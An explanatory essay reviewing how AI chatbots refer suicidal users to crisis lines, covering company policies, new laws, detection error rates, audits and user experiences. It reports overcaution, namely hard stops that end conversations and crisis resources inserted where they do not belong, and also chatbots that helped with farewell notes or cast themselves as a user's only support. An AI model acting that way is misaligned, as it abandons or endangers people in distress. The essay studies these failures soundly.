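# Referring users to human help as an AI safety default: what it does and what it costs

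## What a handoff is and why chatbots make one by default

In a handoff, an AI system directs a user to a human or a human service. For example, when a person tells ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that they no longer want to live, the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, a phone, text or chat service where trained staff or volunteers talk with people in distress. It recommends an ambulance to someone with chest pain and a lawyer to someone with an eviction notice. Most companies treat the handoff as the default for users who may be in danger, and since late 2025 several US states and China have required some version of it.

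Suicidal crisis has the most rules and research. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that suicidal ideation ranges from a passive wish to be dead to an intent to act, and that people move along that range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. So the same stock reply goes to people in very different states.

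### Forms of handoff

The simplest form is the bare referral, in which the chatbot gives a name, a number or a link but no help in making contact. In the United States the number is usually 988, which people can call or text to reach the 988 Lifeline, a national crisis line made up of over 200 local centres. In a hard stop, the chatbot gives the referral and then refuses to continue the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz think this may itself be harmful, since it can amount to abandoning someone in the middle of a crisis.

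In a warm transfer, the first helper connects the user to a person before leaving. A doctor might do this by bringing a counsellor into the room and staying until the patient and the counsellor are talking. It is an open question whether a chatbot can do anything equivalent. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that put suicidal users directly in touch with a human.

A system can also notify someone the user trusts, such as a parent or a friend, so the user doesn't have to make contact first. The most minimal handoff is advice to "consult a professional," which names an occupation but leaves the user to find a practitioner, pay for the visit and wait for the appointment.

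### The chain from trigger to care

For a referral to do all that its designers hope, seven things have to happen in order:

1. Trigger: the system detects a sign of danger in what the user writes.
2. Message: it shows a referral that is correct and fits the user's country and need.
3. Reaction: the user reads the referral and takes it as help, as a brush-off or as noise.
4. Contact: the user calls, texts or books.
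5. Answer: somebody at the service picks up.
6. Help: the conversation lowers the person's distress or danger.
7. Onward care: the person gets to treatment that lasts longer than one call.

If any link fails, the later ones have no effect. Even excellent counsellors can't help a user who saw the number and closed the window. Small losses also compound. If each of the seven links held nine times in ten (an invented figure for illustration), only about 48% of the people who needed the handoff would get to the end of it. But a failure at a later link doesn't undo what came before it, so a good talk with a counsellor still has value even if the person never sees a therapist.

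Psychiatry has an older model of the same kind, the Goldberg-Huxley pathway to care, in which recognition, disclosure, referral and access each filter out some people. Saltz and Leibowicz list the barriers as stigma, cost, waiting lists, distance, distrust of institutions, and fear of involuntary hospitalisation.

One death shows how a referral can fail after its first steps succeed. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an NPR story from August 2026, Laura Reiley describes the months before her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025. Rottenberg had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and it had recommended a therapist and 988. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988. She already had a therapist, who did not know that she was suicidal. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because it came as a long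 list of bullet points. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but in a log of the conversation, the referral would count as successfully delivered.

### Where the default came from

Chatbot makers inherited the bare referral from older products. Search engines have shown crisis numbers to people who search for suicide for over a decade, and social networks adopted similar banners. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) says that the overwhelming majority of technology-mediated responses to mental health crises still refer users to a hotline. In one exception, when Tumblr users searched for terms such as "self-harm", researchers offered them a brief one-off psychological programme instead of a phone number, and it reduced users' self-hate.

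The banner moved from search results to chatbots with little change. It makes sense on a page of search results, where the exchange ends once the results appear. A chatbot conversation continues, often for weeks, with a user who may have grown attached to the chatbot.

The second ancestor is gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to recognise someone at risk and connect them to help. The best-known course is Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), which its advocates compare to CPR. The helper first asks the person directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. The helper then tries to persuade them to accept help, and only after that refers them to a service. The theory behind it, according to Ajmani and colleagues, is that human connection protects people in crisis, whether it comes from a therapist, a peer or a helpline volunteer.

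Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might be gatekeepers of this sort, asking questions and directing people to care without being emergency services themselves. A referral alone, though, includes only the last of QPR's three steps. It omits the questioning and persuading, which are meant to get a reluctant person to the phone.

### How many people the default concerns

The most widely cited figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani and colleagues combine this with an estimate of 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people a week.

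Michigan Public's story gives a higher number, over 1.35 million, but it still applies the October 2025 rate, now to a user base of 900 million. The increase comes from ChatGPT's growth, so it doesn't show whether the share of users in crisis has changed.

OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially. Such conversations are rare, so small changes in measurement move the result a lot. To catch a useful share of the true cases, its detection system has to accept some false alarms, but the 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who hint. (A separate figure, 0.05% of messages, includes implicit signs but counts messages rather than people.) The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, around a million people a week worldwide on one product.

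### What the companies do

OpenAI trains its models to direct people to professional resources such as crisis helplines and encourage them to reach out to friends, family or a mental health professional. The referral usually doesn't end the conversation. In one sample reply OpenAI published, to a user with frightening delusions, ChatGPT suggests a doctor, a trusted friend and 988, then invites the user to keep talking. In May 2026 the company added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen in advance.

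Saltz and Leibowicz compared the published policies of Anthropic and Google as of February 2026. Anthropic used a classifier, a separate model that sorts messages, to detect suicide and self-harm in conversations with Claude, and displayed a crisis banner when the classifier flagged one. Google's policy for Gemini came closest to a hard stop. If the system rated a prompt as highly likely to concern self-harm or suicide, it redirected the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

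The practice is common but not universal. Meta gives developers who build on its Llama models tools to block self-harm content or show banners, and lets them decide whether to turn these on. Saltz and Leibowicz found no policy on the subject for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

None of the companies was sending self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reason was to respect the uniquely private nature of conversations with ChatGPT.

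### What the law requires

New York's law is the older of the two American laws in force that matter most here. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service. The accompanying section on notices took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

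California followed on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025; SB 243) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the system can hold a human-like relationship across several interactions and meet social needs, rather than on how the company markets it, so a general-purpose assistant could plausibly fall under it.

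From July 2027, operators must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notifications they issued. That number covers only the second link of the chain, so an operator can comply in full without learning whether anyone made contact. Each notification adds one to the total whether the user calls 988 or closes the window, and a user who sees the notice five times adds five.

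Oregon's chatbot law treats the referral as a first step, though it doesn't specify what intervention should follow. An earlier draft of the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* would have had the chatbot keep repeating the referral until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. The final text, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), drops the repetition. The first response must still give contact details and a link for 988 (or, for users under 25, a youth peer-support line). If the user continues, the operator must have drawn on clinical best practice to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides.

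By mid-2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws, though its list names only eleven. All of these laws require operators to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington to self-harm connected with eating disorders. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to a table from WashU Law. California and Oregon allow private lawsuits, while in New York the Attorney General enforces the law.

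California has since gone further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to give a clear referral to every child who needs one. If the operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must also either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child streamlined access to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent line, or do both. A button that dials the number would seem to satisfy the second option, which is easier for the child than a bare referral but falls short of a warm transfer. The law therefore doesn't always require operators to alert parents when a chatbot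 detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that it does. These duties begin on 1 July 2027.

China's rules put more of the work on the provider. Under measures in force since 15 July 2026, a companion service that detects a life-threatening situation must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this logistically complicated and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Latham & Watkins do not list takeover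 among the duties in the final measures.

### The developers' case

The case for the default starts with the fact that a chatbot can't see the user, go to their door or sit with them until morning. The chatbot also usually doesn't know about earlier suicide attempts or self-harm, which Saltz and Leibowicz call the most reliable indicators of future risk. Clinicians work under a duty of care, with legal rules about when to override a patient's privacy and send help. A trained person can ask a follow-up question, judge the answer, arrange treatment and check a week later that it happened.

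OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of what they process, and described work to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A developer that knows its safeguards can fail also has a good reason to want a human involved early.

Some of the industry's critics agree that people in crisis need human help. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people with intent to die "need to be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". The sixteen mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed also saw human connection as essential in managing a crisis. Reiley objects that ChatGPT gave her daughter an alternative to sharing her despair with the people around her.

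I think this is a strong argument for involving a person, and a weaker one for the bare referral.

The argument for a handoff assumes that someone is available and that the user is willing to go to them. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't get to a professional or were afraid of burdening others. The respondents came through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so they may not be typical. Giving such users a phone number sends them back to the kind of help they had already failed to get or decided against. The argument also doesn't justify a hard stop, because a chatbot that can't visit someone can still keep talking to them while they decide whether to call. Wilcox would prefer to have a trained person join the conversation and ask the user what is going on.

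## What triggers a referral and what the chatbot then says

A chatbot refers a user to human help when the system flags that the user may be in danger. The flag can come from the model that writes the replies, a separate classifier, or both.

### How systems detect risk

When the model itself decides whether to refer a user, it checks for signs of risk as it writes its reply. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this works in Sona, an AI wellness chatbot. Sona's developers told it to act whenever a user openly mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If a user instead gave several subtler hints, such as hopelessness, giving possessions away or sudden calm after depression, Sona was supposed to ask outright whether they were safe.

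A classifier runs alongside the chatbot and can check a single message or a whole conversation. When it flags either, the product can show a banner or alert a clinician, regardless of what the chatbot has written.

A classifier and the chatbot's own conversational model can each catch what the other misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that uses both. Another language model searched the conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged but Ash's classifier hadn't. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80. In 77 of these, Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources anyway, and the other three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. However, four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, and this part of the audit could only find cases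 the other model had flagged. As a check, clinicians also read 600 random conversations. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, and all six users had received crisis resources. That's reassuring, but six cases are too few to learn much about rare failures.

Signals that build up over a long conversation are harder to detect. One Ash user invented a private code, with symbols for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the messages because they never explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Sona's developers had a classifier read the full transcript after each conversation, along with summaries of earlier ones. This gives the classifier more context, but the alert goes out only after the conversation ends.

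In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients messaging the open-source model OLMo-2-32b. The clients revealed one risk factor per message, such as an earlier suicide attempt. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. This was a single, fairly small model from 2025, so current chatbots may behave differently.

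Chatbots generally respond better to explicit statements of suicide risk than to ambiguous ones. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from before 2026 and found that chatbots did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or the risk moderate. More recent tests had similar results. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay, tested models on role plays that 50 clinicians had designed, and the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that Transluce, a nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models are now far less likely to encourage suicide. But most were still too willing to help with a task, such as a farewell note, when the user's distress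 should have been apparent.

### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. Neither tells you how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how common the risk is:

share of alarms that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

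OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in every million. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier has a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%. It would flag 960 of those 1,500 people and miss 540. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 998,500, or 19,970 people. Only 4.6% of the roughly 20,900 people flagged would show such signs.

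If specificity rises to 99.9%, false alarms fall to about 1,000, and roughly half of the people flagged are at risk. Raising sensitivity instead would help much less. If specificity stayed at 98%, only about 7% of the people flagged would be at risk, even if the classifier caught all 1,500 people who are.

Real detectors vary a lot in accuracy, and even a single detector's accuracy can vary between datasets. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a crisis filter they had built at Verily, a health technology company. On 1,800 synthetic messages, half of them about a crisis, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, its sensitivity was almost the same, but its specificity dropped to 85.9%. The table applies these rates to the same million users.

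| Detector | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Wrongly flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 64% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 960 | 540 | 19,970 | 4.6% |
| Illustration, 64% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 960 | 540 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| Filter of Nelson and colleagues, own messages | 1,485 | 15 | about 8,000 | 16% |
| Same filter, outside messages | 1,473 | 27 | about 140,800 | 1% |

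A specificity of 99.9% is possible, at a price. OpenAI's general moderation tool reached it on the Verily messages, but it caught only 41.9% of the crises. (Part of the reason is that the tool doesn't cover all the kinds of crisis in the test, which also included abuse and neglect.)

A larger share of a detector's alarms are correct where risk is more common. In the random sample of Ash conversations, 1% contained suicidal or self-harm content, several times the rate OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. The language model that searched them had a specificity of 99.2%, and six of its eleven alarms were correct.

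The table treats each user as a single case, but a classifier that runs on every message has many more chances to be wrong. At a specificity of 99.9% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since a person writing a crime novel may set off a dozen false alarms while most users set off none.

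When the chatbot misses someone in danger, they get no referral and have to find help unprompted. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the chatbot does in response. In the first row of the table there are about 21 false alarms for each correct one, so flagging is worthwhile if a correct referral does at least 21 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Showing a phone number plausibly meets that standard. A hard stop is much less likely to, because it also cuts off the novelist and the grieving relative. Calling a parent or the police on the same evidence would be worse still. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for showing a phone number and a much higher one for anything that interrupts the user or alerts someone else.

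False alarms also use up clinicians' time where a human follows up each alert. During the second phase of the Sona study, clinicians completed 71 assessments, 21 of them after something a user had said in chat and the rest after a questionnaire. Thirty were negative, and only one found that the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time of the call. The other 40 found recent suicidal thoughts or an earlier attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts. Those 40 weren't clearly false alarms. Similarly, some of the people counted as "wrongly" flagged in the arithmetic above will have milder suicidal ideation than the kind included in OpenAI's 0.15% figure, and may be glad to be given a helpline number.

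### From missing numbers to near-universal referral

In early tests, chatbots often gave no referral. KJZZ (2023) reported that ChatGPT failed to point to crisis resources almost 80% of the time when researchers asked it about addiction, violence, and mental and physical health.

By 2025 the more common problem was a late or wrong referral. The therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* evaluated seven chatbots, only three of which gave a specific number to call in an emergency. Claude and a Character.AI chatbot did so two messages after the user indicated suicidal ideation. McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots suicide-related questions and found that ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*.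 This may have done little harm. If it was the 988 Lifeline's old ten-digit number, callers would still have got through, since The Verge listed that number as available in December 2025.

Giving emergency numbers for the wrong country is a more serious fault. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, at Wroclaw Medical University, sent a series of increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots. Five were general-purpose models and the rest were mostly mental health apps. According to Scienceline, the researchers rated 15 of the chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 at first gave numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* says the biggest problem is getting the emergency number right.

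Robert Hart, a reporter in London, got similar results in December 2025 for his Verge article *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*. He told several chatbots that he was struggling and having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line number. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave correct British numbers straight away. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer. When he asked again without mentioning self-harm, it gave him resources for Florida. Meta called this a technical glitch and fixed it. Replika, a companion app, ignored his disclosure and chatted about its own name.

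One person's test in one city is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs, but it shows that the fault was avoidable, because Claude and Meta AI could both tell Hart where he was when he asked. Ashleigh Golden, chief clinical officer of Wayhaven, a health technology company for college students, told him that someone in a crisis may be unable to work around a wrong number and may stop trying.

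Ash also gave Hart the American 988 number in London, although by December it showed a pop-up with the right British resources as well. The Ash audit counted a conversation as a success if the chatbot gave 988 or other crisis resources, so a conversation in which a British user received only the American number could have counted as a success, although Ash's maker says that the vast majority of its users are in the United States.

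Specialised apps generally do no better. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored the crisis features of AI mental health apps. The apps averaged 24.9 points out of 65, and none earned a "Good" rating.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

By September 2026 the leading chatbots almost always gave a referral when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts outright. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all the referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

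However, all the opening messages were fairly explicit, ranging from a wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. The audit therefore shows that chatbots respond to explicit disclosures, but it did not test whether they respond to the hints and ambiguous remarks that they missed in other studies.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what the chatbot did after its first referral. The simulated user declined the referral, saying they'd rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot said. A language model judged whether each reply contained a referral, counting any suggestion to contact someone outside the conversation, including a friend.

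The chatbots differed widely in persistence, the number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending outside help. Persistence averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended outside help after the tenth refusal.

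The table gives results for six of the chatbots, in order of persistence.

| Chatbot | Conversations still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations that returned to the referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
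| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

A higher persistence score doesn't necessarily mean a chatbot is safer. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped referring immediately, but it asked about safety in every reply and repeated the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the subject changed. The score doesn't reflect this because the refusal phase ended at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that left out the referral for one reply to ask what was wrong would score close to zero, even if it would have returned to the crisis line afterwards.

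The same caution applies to the finding that newer versions persisted less. Persistence fell in all five model lines in which Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions. It fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines, slightly in Google's, and from a level already near zero in Anthropic's two. But in two of the five lines, GPT Sol and Claude Opus, the newer version was more likely to return to the referral after the change of subject. The audit can't show why these changes happened. Developers might have decided that repetition annoys people, or the drop in persistence might be a side effect of training for something else.

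Chatbots' persistence depended far more on which chatbot the user was talking to than on the severity of the disclosure. When the user had disclosed intent to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, chatbots kept up the referral through 1.26 more refusals on average. They also returned to it more often after the change of subject, in 68% of conversations compared with 40%.

The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support instead (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17), which may be the most worrying result. Gatekeeper training, by contrast, teaches people to direct someone at risk to other help.

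Hardly any chatbot tried barrier reduction, which means asking why someone won't use a service and responding to that reason. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was in the way. Most of these chatbots now do the questioning and referring in Question, Persuade, Refer, but still leave out the persuading. The trials discussed later address whether asking about barriers gets more people to make contact.

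The audit was limited to English conversations with a simulated user who had no age, history or circumstances. This user refused in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain or change their mind. One person checked the coding of the replies' content on a sample of 100, so the figures on safety questions and barriers are less certain than those on persistence.

Nepal and colleagues also reached the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software developers use, without the extra instructions and filters of the consumer apps. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent five models the same 30 questions by both routes, 100 times each. When a model directly answered one of the riskier questions, the answer included a referral 74% of the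 time in the apps and 64% through the API. So apps may well refer more often than Nepal and colleagues' figures suggest. But Cantor and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't show whether apps also persist longer after a refusal.

Nepal and colleagues recorded whether a chatbot named a service, but they did not check the number it gave. Their results therefore don't show whether chatbots still give numbers for the wrong country, as some did in 2025, or still name services that have closed. Even with a near-perfect referral rate, a fair number of referrals could fail to connect the user to help.

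### What benchmarks reward

Developers train chatbots to do well on what they can measure, so the way tests score a referral matters. Critics often complain that these tests reward a chatbot for mentioning a service, whether or not anyone would use it.

VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from the company Spring Health, is a good test of the complaint. In the version that Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe, a language model plays 100 different users, who vary in age, suicide risk and willingness to disclose. It holds two conversations as each of them, up to 30 turns long. A second model then works through as many as 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no, and rates the chatbot on five dimensions:

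- whether it detects potential risk
- whether it asks questions to confirm the risk
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether the conversation is supportive
- whether it keeps to the limits of an AI

The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

A bare referral can't get the top mark under VERA-MH. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues define best practice in guiding users to human care as giving a specific and appropriate crisis resource, encouraging both professional care and human connection, addressing the user's barriers to seeking help, and offering coping strategies. Six clinicians applied an earlier version of the rubric to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They found a high potential for harm in 15% of their ratings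 because the chatbot hadn't given a valid round-the-clock crisis resource, and in 11.5% because it hadn't addressed barriers to using one. To that extent the complaint is wrong about VERA-MH, which penalises the omission that Nepal and colleagues found in 98% of replies urging help.

The complaint is right in another way, because VERA-MH scores only the text of the conversation, and a simulated user can't phone anyone. A chatbot can score well for asking about barriers without getting any real person to call. The benchmark also deliberately ignores pop-ups and any process that brings in a human from outside the conversation. This makes models easier to compare, but a company that built a one-tap call button or a warm transfer would gain nothing on its score. Either feature might raise uptake, the share of people given a referral who try to contact the service.

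Referral is also hard for experts to score. The clinicians disagreed in 34% of comparisons on guiding users to human care, compared with 25% overall. Across all five dimensions, their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Some of the disagreement is probably due to loose wording in the rubric, but it suggests that clinicians don't yet agree on what a good referral from a chatbot looks like.

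Cruder tests are more open to the complaint, and they can also be criticized for rewarding chatbots that say as little as possible. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash a set of 30 questions about suicide that other researchers use to count how often a chatbot answers directly. Ash directly answered about 5% of the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while the three GPT-5 models answered all of them. A test that treats fewer direct answers as safer would rate Ash best, even though clinicians saw little risk in answering these questions. Cantor and colleagues point out that refusing to answer can itself do harm.

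Training can build this kind of caution into the models themselves. Nepal and colleagues cite an April 2026 paper, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, which argues that safety training can make chatbots less helpful clinically by inserting crisis resources where they don't belong. Two studies described in the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* fit this argument. One found that chatbots showed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios but missed more obvious cases of high risk. The other found evidence-based suicide prevention content in only 4% of replies to suicide-related queries. A chatbot that refers lower-risk users and misses high-risk ones has a problem detecting risk, so referring less often, or more often, across the board would only trade one kind of error for the other.

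## How people in distress take a scripted referral

Most of the evidence on how users react to a referral comes from two studies that asked people about their past conversations with chatbots. By coincidence, each surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16.

Ajmani and colleagues asked American adults for written accounts of using AI in a mental health crisis. They also interviewed experts, including six clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as young or rural people. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals, which include crisis referrals and other replies in which a chatbot declines a request or changes the subject. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

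Both samples are small and self-selected, and the users were describing events from memory. Neither study measured a clinical outcome, such as whether anyone's suicidal thoughts eased, and neither could include people who had died. Both surveys date from mid-2025, so the users were describing older models than today's. The studies are useful for learning how a referral can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

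### Why people had gone to a chatbot

How people take a referral depends partly on why they hadn't already gone to a person. Of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, 33% were afraid that people would judge them, 32% couldn't reach a professional or a peer at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. Some of those who couldn't reach anyone had a regular therapist who wasn't available during the crisis. For 40%, the trigger was something painful in a relationship, often with a person they would normally have turned to. One respondent's problem was with their boyfriend, who was their only support.

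A larger and more recent survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), suggests that access matters less than these figures imply. It covered 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Most were already in treatment. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people.

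A phone number is little help to someone who expects to be a nuisance to whoever answers. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Varadarajan and colleagues draw on, the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the desire to die. If that's right, some of the people who most need to "reach out to a friend" will find it hardest to do.

Varadarajan and colleagues also found that the more serious people's condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. One possible explanation is that people with serious conditions have learned from experience that escalation goes badly for them, in which case developers should listen to their preferences. Another is that the condition itself may make help look pointless, which psychologists call help negation. The preference would then be part of the problem, and a chatbot that simply deferred to it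 would fail the people in most danger.

### What they did after the conversation

Most of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents did something constructive after talking to a chatbot: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a crisis line, including those whose chatbot had kept recommending one.

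That zero is limited evidence against referrals. Only four of the 53 said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. More than half had never tried a crisis line, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. The researchers also didn't ask for transcripts, so we don't know how many respondents received a referral. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people who get a referral contact the service. There would be a 7% chance that nobody made contact if all 53 had got a referral, and a 36% chance if only 20 had.

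It's also hard to tell whether the people who went to sleep had calmed down or given up on the conversation. Ajmani and colleagues treat sleep as a worse outcome than seeking help, but as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That may be true of someone who needed to get through the night, but one respondent who went to sleep had become more and more frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

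Ajmani and colleagues think that referrals fail because they come before the person is ready to act. They use the stages of change model, in which a person first contemplates a change, then prepares for it and then acts. In their view, someone who confides in a chatbot is contemplating help but hasn't yet worked out whom to contact or what to say, and a referral alone skips that preparation. They still want chatbots to offer referrals, but alongside a conversation that prepares the user to act on them. This is a plausible explanation of the frustrated respondent's night, but the researchers adopted the model while analysing the accounts, so those accounts can't also serve as a test of it.

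Although 79% of respondents were satisfied with the AI conversation, this is also limited evidence that it was good for them. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* points out that users can find a chatbot helpful even when it isn't clinically appropriate, and that young people who feel helped may take longer to seek human support.

### Cold or patronising wording

People discussing scripted referrals often treat four complaints as one: the wording is cold, the chatbot repeats itself, the conversation ends, and users don't trust the service they're referred to. Better wording could largely fix the coldness but would do much less about the other three.

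One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilised, because he obviously knew that doctors existed. Another interviewee, U1, felt shame when a refusal implied that she had brought up something inappropriate. She has a disability, and was also upset when a chatbot suggested a walk outside.

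A developer could fix these faults by rewriting the message. U1 preferred an apology used by the companion app Replika, which says it is still learning how to talk about a topic and so attributes the limitation to the software rather than to her. One professional suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use, because even a small choice reminds people that they have some control.

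Softer wording can also backfire. U1 learned to recognise the stock phrases in a chatbot's otherwise warm replies, and she disliked them more than a blunt refusal because they made it harder to tell when the chatbot was following a safety rule. She is only one user, but Varadarajan and colleagues' participants also ranked honesty above warmth. Users may therefore respond better to a referral if the chatbot openly explains why it is giving one than if it disguises the referral as ordinary conversation.

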